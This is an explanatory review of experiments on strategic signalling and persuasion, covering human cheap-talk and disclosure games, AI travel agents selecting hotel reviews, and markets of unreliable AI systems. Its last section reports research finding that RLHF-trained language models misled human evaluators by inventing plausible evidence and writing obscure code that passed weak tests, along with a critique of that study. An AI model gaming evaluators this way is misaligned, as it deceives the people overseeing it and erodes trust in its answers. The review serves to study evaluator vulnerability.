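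Receivers earned significantly more with evidence than without it. When senders controlled the evidence, they almost always revealed their higher number, and receivers mainly considered whether that number was high enough. When receivers controlled it, they checked the lower of the two claims about a third of the time and mainly considered whether the number matched the claim. A match is weaker evidence than it looks, since a sender can tell the truth about one number and inflate the other. Even so, receivers' earnings did not differ significantly depending on who controlled the evidence.

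Burdea and colleagues then worked out which rules would have done well against these senders. A receiver with the power to check should have checked the higher claim and accepted only if the claimed sum was high enough, the checked number matched the claim, and that number was high. This rule is hard for a dishonest sender to exploit and still lets the receiver benefit from senders who confess.

### Costly signals

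Costly signalling games often have several equilibria, and refinements are meant to predict which will occur. Brandts and Holt tested this in 1992 with games modelled on Spence's account of education. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they varied the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. The more refined equilibrium was more common under some payoffs and the less refined one under others, so refinement did not reliably predict which equilibrium would appear.

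They attribute this to beliefs that people form during the early rounds, before play has settled. In the running example, suppose that senders at first justify 30% of their correct answers and 60% of their wrong ones, perhaps because they worry more about the wrong ones. The chance that a justified answer is correct is then 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, and evaluators learn to reject it. Senders stop writing justifications, so evaluators see no new evidence that could change their minds. Under condition D1, an evaluator should treat an unexpected justification as a sign of a correct answer, but these evaluators have learned from experience that justified answers are usually wrong.

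*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares the Brandts–Holt account with a more general learning model, in which people weigh both the payoffs they received and those they could have had. The Brandts–Holt account predicted the direction in which people switched strategies but not how quickly they switched, which the general model predicted better.

Other experiments also suggest that past play matters more than the logic of equilibrium refinements. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms knew more about their value than investors did and could spend money on a signal that had no productive value. Equilibrium dominance, the idea behind the intuitive criterion, often predicted poorly when another equilibrium would have left the players better off. Investors based their bids mainly on what firms' earlier signalling choices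 had led them to expect.

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, used games to test successively stricter refinements of Nash equilibrium against each other. They found that receivers' choices tended to match equilibrium outcomes, while senders followed no single decision rule, and concluded that outcomes depend on the particular game. Receivers may come closer to equilibrium than senders do in simple costly-signalling games, but their reaction to a signal they have rarely seen probably depends on how senders first used it.

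### Senders who commit in advance

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) combines cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in one experiment. The sender announces a rule for sending messages, then learns the truth and may secretly revise the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revised rule otherwise, so a higher ρ means stronger commitment.

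In the running example, a committed sender can label every correct answer and half of the wrong ones "verified" and have all of them accepted. If ρ is only 0.8, the evaluator knows that a sender with a chance to revise will label every wrong answer. To keep the overall bluffing rate at one half, the announced rule can bluff on only 37.5% of wrong answers, because

0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5.

If ρ is below one half, the secret revisions alone push the rate above 50%, and no announcement can persuade her.

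Commitment has the opposite effect when the sender can withhold the truth but can't lie. Without commitment, the sender proves that each correct answer is correct, and the evaluator learns everything. A fully committed sender can do better by proving that half of the wrong answers are wrong and saying nothing about the remaining 75 in 100 answers. Two thirds of those are correct, so the evaluator accepts them all. With full commitment, the evaluator should therefore learn the same amount whether or not the sender can lie.

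The results of Fréchette and colleagues match the direction of these predictions. As commitment grew, communication became more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not. Receivers also responded more to a message from the announced rule when that rule was more likely to apply. In an extra treatment, described in the *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”*, senders gave more information when receivers were made harder to persuade, as theory predicts.

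With little commitment, senders who could lie communicated more than equilibrium predicts, and those who could not lie communicated less, in line with earlier work. With strong commitment, the pattern reversed, so senders who could lie communicated too little and those who could not communicated too much. Even with full commitment, receivers learned more when senders could not lie, although theory predicts no difference.

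A dislike of lying can't explain this, because it wouldn't make senders who could lie reveal too little. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind" and act as if they could always revise. In the running example, such a sender would label everything "verified" and have every answer rejected. Under a rule against lying, the same sender would prove all the correct answers and win 50 acceptances instead of 75. In treatments with partial commitment, the researchers observed each sender with and without the power to revise, and found a group who behaved this way.

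### Forecasts made for reputation

In all these games the sender wants a particular response. A forecaster may instead want to look well informed, and that alone can distort a forecast. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested whether evaluators recognize this distortion.

The reporter draws a ball from an urn and reports the colour of its shell. The ball also has a hidden core, and both shell and core can be blue or orange. In an informative urn, the two colours always match. In an uninformative urn, the shell's colour is unrelated to the core's. Neither player knows which type of urn the ball came from, and both start with even odds on the two types. The evaluator sees the report and then the core, and states the probability that the urn was informative. The higher that probability, the more the reporter earns. A reporter who sees a blue shell has to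 report blue, but one who sees an orange shell may report either colour.

When 60% of cores are blue, an orange shell means that the core is orange with probability 2/3. A reporter who expects to be believed should tell the truth, since being accurate makes the reporter look well informed. When 80% are blue, the core behind an orange shell is still more likely to be blue, with probability 57%. The reporter then does better to report blue, even after seeing an orange shell.

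What should the evaluator conclude from a blue report? It depends on how often reporters turn an orange shell into a blue report:

| Orange shells reported as blue | Chance the urn is informative if the core is blue | If the core is orange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0% |
| Half | 57% | 40% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The more often reporters misreport, the less evaluators can learn about them from whether a blue report was accurate. Meloso and colleagues found that reporters misreported more often when 80% of cores were blue, as theory predicts. They also misreported when honesty could have been an equilibrium. Evaluators reacted more strongly to accuracy when misreporting was more common, although they should have reacted less.

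Despite this error, evaluators ranked the combinations of report and core in the right order, and their assessments of orange reports, which reporters couldn't fake, did not change with reporters' incentives. The researchers reproduced the error with a learning model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. If this model is right, evaluators thought that a reporter who played safe and happened to be right had told the truth.

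In further sessions, human reporters faced computerised evaluators. When the program treated every report as true and the cores were 60% blue, reporters learned to be honest. When the program started with no view and learned from experience, reporters misreported about as much as with human evaluators. A trusting evaluator can therefore sometimes get better information than a suspicious one, but only where a trusted reporter does better by being honest.

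### Four explanations

Several models try to account for these departures. The first three change how the evaluator reasons and the fourth changes what the sender wants.

Level-k reasoning starts from the literal meaning of a message. In Minozzi and Woon's game with a gap of 40, a literal sender with a target of −20 says "−20". A sender who expects to be believed says "20", and one who expects the receiver to subtract 40 says "60". As long as people stop after a few steps, messages still rise and fall with the truth, which produces the overcommunication that experimenters find. But any one message is ambiguous, because a receiver who hears "60" might reasonably choose 60, 20 or −20, depending on how many steps she thinks the sender took.

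In the running example, a literal reader accepts every justified answer, and an evaluator who expects constant bluffing rejects them all. A trusting evaluator who thinks one round further may therefore go straight from accepting all of them to rejecting all of them, skipping the equilibrium acceptance rate of 60%.

Cursed equilibrium, an idea of the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, describes people who underestimate how much another person's behaviour depends on what that person knows. The evaluator correctly sees how often senders write justifications, but she partly overlooks that they write more of them for correct answers. Her belief is a weighted average of the initial probability and the Bayesian one:

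belief = χ × initial probability + (1 − χ) × Bayesian probability,

where χ (the Greek letter chi) runs from 0 for a fully rational person to 1 for someone who makes no inference at all. With half of the wrong answers bluffed and a χ of 0.4, her belief after a justification is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6.

This is below 2/3, so she rejects every justified answer. Credulity therefore predicts that readers give a justification too much weight, while cursedness predicts that they give it too little.

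If the sender adapts to cursed evaluators, the bluffing rate changes too. Bluffing benefits the sender only if justified answers are reliable enough to raise a cursed evaluator's belief to 2/3. With a χ of 0.4, this requires 78% of justified answers to be correct, so the sender bluffs on only 29% of wrong answers. Cursed evaluators accept 60% of justified answers in this equilibrium, while a rational outsider with the same record would accept them all.

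In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed, people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. In the common version, the evaluator accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λg)),

where g is her expected gain from accepting and λ measures how sensitive she is to it. With half of the wrong answers bluffed, g is zero, so she accepts half of the justified answers whatever her λ. In the full equilibrium, the sender makes similar mistakes and each side allows for the other's. The table assumes a λ of 3 and holds the sender's behaviour fixed.

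| Justified answers accepted | 20% of wrong answers bluffed | 40% bluffed | 50% bluffed | 80% bluffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to actual play | 100% | 100% | any rate | 0% |
| Literal reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cursed reader (χ = 0.4) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantal response (λ = 3) | 82% | 61% | 50% | 27% |

At a bluffing rate of 50%, the three models make completely different predictions, but the evaluator loses nothing whichever choice she makes. At 20% and 80%, the cursed evaluator makes the same choices as a perfectly strategic one. An experimenter could detect her mistake only at rates between 29% and 50%, where she rejects answers she should accept.

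Reactions to silence do little to distinguish credulity from cursedness, because both predict too much trust in it. In the earlier example, 80% of answers are correct and the AI shows a proof for most of them, so an answer without proof has only a 55% chance of being correct. A literal reader sees no claim, still puts the chance at 80%, and accepts the answer. A cursed reader with a χ of 0.48 or more puts the chance above 2/3 and also accepts. The misplaced trust in silence that Jin and colleagues found is therefore consistent with both explanations, whereas overreliance on cheap talk fits credulity and counts against cursedness.

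Quantal response helps describe the noise that other models leave unexplained. In a 2020 version of their paper, Burdea and colleagues called the behaviour of receivers who saw evidence a "noisy best response". Fréchette and colleagues fitted their data with a quantal response model whose groups of senders included the commitment-blind. The model reproduced a considerable part of the unexpected gap between their two communication rules. A good fit is limited evidence, however, because such a model can fit many patterns if the researcher can choose how noisy people are.

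Lying aversion is a dislike of making false statements, even when nobody will find out. If some senders won't lie, messages become informative without any mistake by the receiver. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes a model in which senders dislike a lie more the further it is from the truth. Every sender then exaggerates, and a sophisticated receiver can correct for the exaggeration, but a naive receiver is deceived.

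Different games seem to need different explanations. An aversion to lying explains why some senders in Burdea and colleagues' experiment admitted that their numbers were bad, but not why receivers failed to benefit from these admissions, or why reporters in the forecasting experiment misreported when honesty could have been an equilibrium.

### Experience and feedback

Repetition helps receivers most when they have to interpret a sender's silence. Jin and colleagues found insufficient scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", and Burdea and colleagues note that several disclosure experiments came closer to full disclosure with repetition and feedback. A receiver who learns after each round what the silent sender was hiding soon sees that it was usually bad.

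Full disclosure doesn't always happen outside the laboratory, however. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unravelling failed. Burdea and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which receivers were less sceptical of the evidence when they could choose among competing senders, perhaps because choosing gave them an illusion of control.

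Senders in cheap talk also change with experience. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences sent simultaneous messages to one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. The discount an evaluator learns to apply in early rounds may therefore be wrong in later ones. Overcommunication may be partly due to senders' inexperience, but the 2025 experiment still found it over 30 rounds.

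Evaluators have the most trouble learning when the outcome doesn't reveal what the sender did. In the forecasting game, a correct blue report may come from an honest reporter with a blue shell or a dishonest one with an orange shell, and the evaluator sees the same report and core either way. Meloso and colleagues' evaluators did not learn how reporters' strategies differed between conditions. An evaluator of AI answers may face the same problem, since a confident answer that turns out to be right doesn't show whether the confidence was sincere.

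Even when people learn, they get far less practice than the simple programs that Condorelli and Furlan trained, which usually took up to a million rounds to settle. The costly-signalling experiments also show that learning need not lead to the equilibrium that a refinement selects. It can lead people to stop sending a signal, and then nobody learns more about it.

### When trust is correct

Some of these departures may not be errors. If senders are more honest than equilibrium predicts, a receiver is right to believe them more than it predicts. Burdea and colleagues report that people lie about 20% of the time in typical experiments on individual decisions, where no other player responds to what they say, but close to 80% of the time in some cheap-talk games.

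Suppose senders in the running example claim that every correct answer is correct, and lie about some of the wrong ones. As with the two scripts described earlier, an evaluator should accept the claims if senders lie about 20% of the wrong answers and reject them if senders lie about 80%. Game theory predicts that she ignores the claims in both cases, but ignoring them would lose her money when senders lie about only 20%.

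Blume, Lai and Lim take the objection further by asking how credulous people learned what messages mean. Such people probably learned it in ordinary life, where taking others at their word usually works. Their trust would then resemble that of a rational receiver whose senders are usually honest. On this view, people are misled in the laboratory less because they reason badly than because the senders there have unusually strong reasons to mislead them.

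The objection applies to studies that compare receivers only with equilibrium, such as Cai and Wang's, which found that receivers rely too much on messages. It is weaker where researchers know what senders did. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' study thought better of silent senders than the behaviour of the senders they met justified. Evaluators in Meloso and colleagues' study adjusted in the wrong direction when misreporting rose. Fréchette and colleagues describe a market experiment by Forsythe and others in which theory predicts that no one will trade and that talk will make no difference. People traded more when they were allowed to talk, partly because buyers were too credulous.

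## What happens when the sender is an AI system and a rational benchmark is known?

In the experiments of the last section, people both sent and judged the signals. The hotel game described earlier, in which language models stood in for customers, is the one game that has been played with both human and computer senders. Apel, Erev and colleagues designed it and solved a simplified version in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020). That paper and a later experiment by some of the same researchers come closest to combining a strategic AI system, human evaluators and a solved equilibrium.

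### The hotel game

A travel agent (the sender) and a customer (the evaluator) play ten rounds, each about a different hotel. The agent sees seven real reviews of the hotel, each with the reviewer's score out of ten, and picks one to show the customer. The customer reads the text without the score, then books or stays at home. After she decides, the computer draws one of the seven scores at random and shows it to both players. The customer earns that score minus 8 if she booked and nothing if she stayed at home. The agent earns one point whenever she books, whatever the score.

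The agent can't lie, because every review is genuine, but it can pick a flattering one. Its private information is the hotel's average score, and booking has a positive expected payoff if that score is above 8.

Apel and colleagues used two sets of ten hotels. In the second set, the hotels' averages were 4.56, 6.69, 7.74, 7.91, 8.04, 8.33, 8.89, 9.04, 9.65 and 9.66. A customer who knew these averages would book the six hotels above 8 and expect to earn 5.6 points over the ten rounds. If she booked all ten, she would expect to earn 0.5.

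The full game is too complicated to solve, partly because the agent's reputation changes from round to round and partly because written praise has no precise meaning. Apel and colleagues therefore analysed a version in which the agent picks a review for every hotel at once, the customer sees scores instead of text, and neither side reacts to earlier rounds.

In the equilibrium they found for the second set, the agent shows a review scoring 10 for five hotels, those with averages of 6.69, 7.74, 8.89, 9.04 and 9.66. The customer can't tell which of the five she is looking at, but they average 8.4, so she books. The agent shows a 9.6 for another four hotels, which average 8.5, so she books those too. The worst hotel has no review above 8, and any group of hotels that could share a score with it averages less than 8, so she rejects it. She expects to earn about 4 points from the nine bookings.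 She books the three mediocre hotels because the agent shows the same scores for them as for good ones, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example wins convictions of innocent defendants along with guilty ones.

The rule that reviews must be genuine protects the customer from the worst hotel. Without it, an agent could write its own text and describe all ten hotels alike. Their overall average is just above 8, so a rational customer who learned nothing from the text would still book every one, and her expected earnings would fall from 4 points to 0.5.

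### Human agents and human customers

Apel and colleagues recruited 408 pairs of people online to play with the first set of hotels, where the equilibrium also has nine bookings. Customers booked 7.18 hotels on average, more than the six worth booking but fewer than the nine in equilibrium. Agents exaggerated more as the rounds went by, and bookings slowly declined.

For comparison, 60 other pairs played with scores only. Two hotels had poor averages but some reviews above 8, and in equilibrium the agent shows one of those high scores. Agents who worked with text did this more often than agents who had only scores. Customers who read text were also better at rejecting hotels when the chosen review had a score below 8. Customers who saw only the low score often booked anyway, even though an agent with a better score would normally have shown it.

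Apel and colleagues conclude that language brings play closer to equilibrium. Minozzi and Woon found that free text took play further from it, but their senders wrote their own messages, while Apel and colleagues' agents only selected from reviews that other people had written. The effect on agents may come from reading text rather than sending it. In another version, agents read the reviews but could send only a score, and about 85% of them still picked a score above 8 for the two poor hotels, almost the same share as when they sent text. Reading the reviews seems to have made them bolder, perhaps because it gave them a reason to think that the hotel deserved a high score.

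*Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) states that players do not follow the equilibrium in practice. The first study, which shares three authors with this paper, reports that players with text do. The two papers differ mostly in what they count as following the equilibrium. Agents did tend to show high-scoring reviews for poor hotels, and customers did book more often when the hidden score was high, but customers booked about two hotels fewer than the equilibrium predicts.

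Customers were more likely to book after a low draw than after a high one, which is harder to reconcile with any theory of reputation. A low draw after a glowing review suggests that the agent exaggerates, so it should make the customer more cautious. Apel and colleagues suggest that people who had lost points wanted to win them back. But part of the effect may come from the design. Every customer saw the same ten hotels in random order, so after a bad one, the remaining hotels were better on average and had better reviews.

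### An AI agent with something to sell

Raifer and colleagues replaced the human agent with an AI system built to sell as many hotels as possible. Before each choice, it simulated how the rest of the game might go, using one model trained to predict whether a customer would book and another trained to predict future sales. It chose among the same seven reviews as a human agent would and did not write any text of its own. Its signals were therefore strategic in the sense used here, though it was much simpler than a current language model.

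Against simulated customers, the AI system exaggerated less than human agents had. When a hotel was poor, it tended to show true reviews that praised the surroundings but said little about the room. Of these reviews, 92.5% praised the location and 52.5% praised the metro.

The researchers then had 100 people play against this system and another 100 against a program that always showed the highest-scoring review. Both groups played with the second set of hotels, for which the equilibrium is known. Raifer and colleagues do not compare their results with the equilibrium, but the published figures allow a rough comparison. The first three rows of the table follow from the hotels' average scores, and the last two show what people did.

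| | Hotels booked (of 10) | Customer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who knows every average | 6 | 5.6 |
| Equilibrium | 9 | 4.0 |
| Customer who books everything | 10 | 0.5 |
| People facing the "highest review" program | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| People facing the trained AI | 7.4 | 1.0 |

The "highest review" program comes very close to the equilibrium strategy, since it shows a review above 8 for every hotel that has one. A customer who can tell only whether a review is above 8 should therefore book nine hotels, both in equilibrium and as a best response to the program. People booked one fewer on average.

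That average combines two opposite mistakes. Half of the customers were too choosy. They booked eight hotels or fewer, 6.6 on average, and earned only 0.7 points each because they turned down good hotels along with bad ones. The averages that Raifer and colleagues report imply that 27 people, about a quarter, booked nine hotels, as the equilibrium predicts, and that 23, also about a quarter, booked all ten.

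The trained AI did worse than the simple program with real customers, though it had done slightly better with simulated ones. It got more bookings than the simple program for the four hotels with average scores below 8, and fewer for the other six. Its customers earned little more than they could have expected from booking every hotel without reading the reviews. Since the AI did not always show a flattering review, nine bookings may not have been the best response to it, and we can't tell from these figures what the best response was.

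The points are also less reliable than the bookings, because each payoff depends on a random draw. The 50 people who booked nine or ten hotels from the simple program earned about 3.7 points each. Even if everyone who booked nine had rejected the right hotel, the expected score for the group would have been only 2.4 points each, so they were lucky.

A larger difficulty is that the equilibrium assumes a customer who knows how good the ten hotels are. The real customers could learn that six of the ten were worth booking only by playing, and someone who expected most of the hotels to be bad would have been right to book fewer. The experiment has human evaluators and an AI sender with a stake, but the solved equilibrium is for a simpler game with a better-informed customer, so the gap of one booking can't be attributed to poor strategic reasoning alone.

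### Scripted agents and 87,000 decisions

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) used a phone app to collect a much larger dataset of 87,204 decisions by 245 people, each of whom played against six of twelve scripted agents. The study of simulated customers described earlier used the 210 people who played against the first six agents. The instructions told players that the agent gained from every booking, regardless of the hotel's quality, and invited them to work out each agent's strategy.

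One scripted agent, the "greedy" one, always showed the best review. An "honest" agent showed the best review if the hotel was good and the worst if it was bad. A third agent showed the best review if the customer had booked in the previous round, and otherwise showed a review close to the hotel's average, as if to repair its reputation.

Shapira and colleagues also changed the payoffs. A hotel counted as good if its average was at least 8, and the customer earned a point for booking a good hotel or refusing a bad one. She needed eight to ten points out of ten, depending on the agent, to move on to the next one, and she could try as often as she liked.

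People did much better than chance under these rules. Even at the lowest target, someone who guessed would succeed in about one game in 18 and would need about 110 games to beat all six agents. The median player needed 37. This comparison overstates how well people played, though, because the data include only those who beat all six agents, and people who were bad at the game were more likely to give up.

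Shapira and colleagues also report that players made more correct decisions as they approached the game in which they beat an agent. Some of this improvement would appear even if players had learned nothing, because the last game in each series is by definition one that the player won.

Shapira and colleagues do not test whether players responded to the agents' strategies as a rational customer would. They wanted to predict the players' decisions, not compare them with an equilibrium, and the accuracy they report for players is measured against someone who knows every hotel's quality. Apel and colleagues' equilibrium can't serve as the benchmark because the payoffs differ. In Shapira and colleagues' game, refusing a bad hotel earns as much as booking a good one, and only about half of the hotels were good, so a customer who learned nothing from a review would be nearly indifferent between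 booking and refusing.

When the AI sender follows a fixed script, the better standard is the best response to how it actually plays, and the honest and greedy agents are a natural pair for measuring customers against that standard. When the honest agent shows a glowing review, the hotel is always good. The greedy agent also shows glowing reviews of bad hotels whenever it has them. A customer who understands both strategies should therefore be more willing to book after a glowing review from the honest agent, while one who takes reviews literally would respond to the same review in the same way from either agent. Shapira and colleagues have published the data needed for this test but do not run it in their paper.

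The reported results do not settle whether players kept track of who had misled them. The researchers compared the players with two simple rules. Under the first, a player books if the review sounds good enough. Under the second, a player books only if the agent's recent reviews have matched the hotels. When decisions were grouped by what had happened in the previous two rounds, players' booking rates had a correlation of 0.70 with the first rule and 0.67 with the second. The first rule fits slightly better even though it ignores the agent's record.

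### A market with bad AI systems in it

In the hotel game, the customer judges one claim at a time. A person who uses AI must also decide which system to rely on, and may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) adapted the economist George Akerlof's account of how a market suffers when buyers can't tell good used cars from "lemons".

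The 330 participants made 30 decisions each. They judged whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each correct answer, whether it was their own or the AI system's.

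Erlei and colleagues varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, so only a low label showed for certain which kind a system was. A smaller group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw a second label, for the quality of the data behind each system, which always identified the one good system.

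The benchmark is a Bayesian calculation. Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier studies that people would be right 55% of the time on their own. If p is the chance that the chosen system is good, delegating gives a correct answer with probability

0.9p + 0.15(1 − p),

which is above 55% if p is above about 53%. With six lemons and no labels, p is only 40%, and the participant should answer herself. If she can see the labels, four good systems and two lemons have high ones, so p rises to 4/6, or 67%, and she should delegate. (The expected payoffs printed in the paper differ somewhat from what these figures imply, but they recommend the same choice in every condition.)

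| | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good system, no labels | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a good system, high accuracy label | 88% | 67% | 25% |
| Should delegate without labels | yes | no | no |
| Should delegate with accuracy labels | yes | yes | no |
| Decisions people delegated, both groups together | 60% | 48% | 33% |

The last row follows from the paper's counts of delegated decisions. People delegated less as bad AI systems (lemons) became more common, but the drop was far too small. An average participant should have gone from always delegating to never delegating, a drop of 100 percentage points. The actual drop was 27 points. People used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Some of the shortfall is reasonable, since people who are unusually good at a task should delegate less. On two of the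 three tasks, participants who outperformed the AI systems did delegate less.

Without labels, participants had to learn how common lemons were from their own results. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses hardly improved over time.

Accuracy labels helped people choose between systems but had no significant effect on how often they delegated. With three lemons, participants who saw the labels earned 36 coins more per ten decisions than those who did not, which is equivalent to a little more than one extra correct answer. With six lemons the gain was 24 coins, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from zero.

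When nine of the ten systems were lemons, six had a low label and the other four had a high one. Participants had been told that a third of lemons get a high label, so they could infer from the six low labels that three of the four high-labeled systems were also lemons. A system picked from those four would be right only 34% of the time, much less often than the participant herself, whereas someone who took the labels literally would expect 90%. People used the labels to avoid the obvious lemons, but many did not work out how likely a high-labeled system was to be a lemon.

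### Doing without a system that is known to be good

The group that could identify the good system with certainty did not need to make such an inference, but still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it. This cost them 147 coins on average, the equivalent of about five correct answers, or close to a fifth of what they would have earned by delegating every decision.

Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion as a possible reason, but it can't explain this result. Each decision paid either 30 coins or nothing, so delegating offered a better chance of the same prize, which should appeal equally to cautious and bold people. It is more plausible, as they also suggest, that people overrated their own ability, wanted to stay in control or distrusted the AI despite what they were told. Delegating was also worth only about three or four cents per decision, which may be too little to make someone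 give up a task she finds interesting. The exact percentage is uncertain too, because the group had only 30 people.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people were similarly reluctant to follow an honest AI. In a study of strategic signals, researchers could easily mistake this reluctance for suspicion that the AI was bluffing.

The experiment has human evaluators and a rational benchmark, but no strategic sender. Erlei and colleagues set the quality of every system and decided which lemons would carry a high label. Real suppliers would choose what to disclose, and their choices would change the benchmark. Suppose there are six lemons and their makers find ways to earn the high label more often. Once more than about 58% of lemons have it, the chance that a system with a high label is good falls below 53%, and people should stop delegating. If all lemons have it, the label is uninformative.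 The experiment can't show whether people would notice the change, because the experimenters fixed the labels. The weak response to the number of lemons suggests that many would not, at least not quickly.

### What people expect of an AI opponent

An evaluator's response also depends on what she expects of the AI. In the guessing game described earlier, people chose the equilibrium number more often against language models than against other people.

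The guessing game doesn't show whether people will also play closer to equilibrium when an AI system sends them signals. Nobody in that game knows anything that the others don't, so players have no message to interpret and need only predict a number. The standard prisoner's dilemma, which researchers use to study cooperation, also has no private information or messages, and each player only chooses whether to cooperate. An evaluator, however, has to work out how the sender's message depends on what the sender knows. The cursed reader of the last section could predict perfectly how often an AI justifies its answers and still misjudge what a justification means.

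Believing that the AI is rational also isn't enough to tell the evaluator how she should respond. In the game with costly justifications, a rational AI that gains from every acceptance bluffs on half of its wrong answers, while one that gains only when she accepts a correct answer never bluffs. She should accept every justified answer from the second AI but not every one from the first, so she needs to know what each AI gains as well as how well it reasons.

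The hotel game allows a rough comparison of human and AI senders. Raifer and colleagues report that human agents sold 7.36 hotels on average, while the trained AI sold 7.44. But the AI and the human agents chose different reviews, so customers could have trusted them to different degrees even though sales were nearly equal.

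## Are evaluators misled by AI answers written to convince them?

The reviews and labels in the last section were short and fixed in advance, but a language model can write a new argument for any answer, right or wrong. Several experiments have measured how often such arguments persuade people. The researchers knew the right answers, but none of them calculated an equilibrium, so their results measure evaluators' errors, not their distance from equilibrium. The two can differ because even an evaluator who plays her equilibrium strategy accepts some wrong answers.

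### Training a model for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the answers of small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

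The training rewards stood in for human approval. In the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments (the "specific" reward below) and another on general ratings of chatbots. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

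| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correct, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers judged correct, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgements of all kinds, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements of all kinds, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

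The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators passed about 60% more wrong answers than before. With the specific reward, they were also less accurate than a coin toss.

RLHF seems mainly to have made right and wrong answers harder for evaluators to tell apart, rather than making evaluators more lenient. It barely changed how many answers were right. If that number had not changed at all, the increase in wrong answers approved would be half the sum of the increases in approvals and evaluator mistakes. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 more wrong programs approved in every 100, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. For reading with the specific reward, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. More lenient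 evaluators would have approved more of both.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

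In equilibrium, an evaluator who knows that bluffing has become easier accepts fewer answers. The evaluators in this experiment accepted more, but nobody had told them that anything had changed. The results show how convincing the answers were, but not whether people would have allowed for the AI's training if they had known about it.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues described their set-up as a standard form of RLHF that misled people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but had no way to check them. The model being trained saw only about the first tenth of an average passage, so it usually lacked what it needed to learn to answer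 correctly, though it could still learn to persuade. When the critics used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, it classified nearly nine in ten as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

In the programming task, the set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and they found no sign that the model was learning to mislead. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes,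 the model learned little, but the original pattern did not return. The original result therefore depended on the older model or the prompts as well as the missing text.

This null result came from a test without human evaluators, so it cannot show whether the model's remaining mistakes became more convincing, which can happen even as a model becomes more accurate. The critics also did not rerun the specific reward or the programming task, and wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore less in doubt than the reading results, but it rests on ten evaluators and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

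Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that flawed rewards were part of the design. They withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source, and they point out that widely used training software commonly shortens inputs. They never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones, and this is correct.

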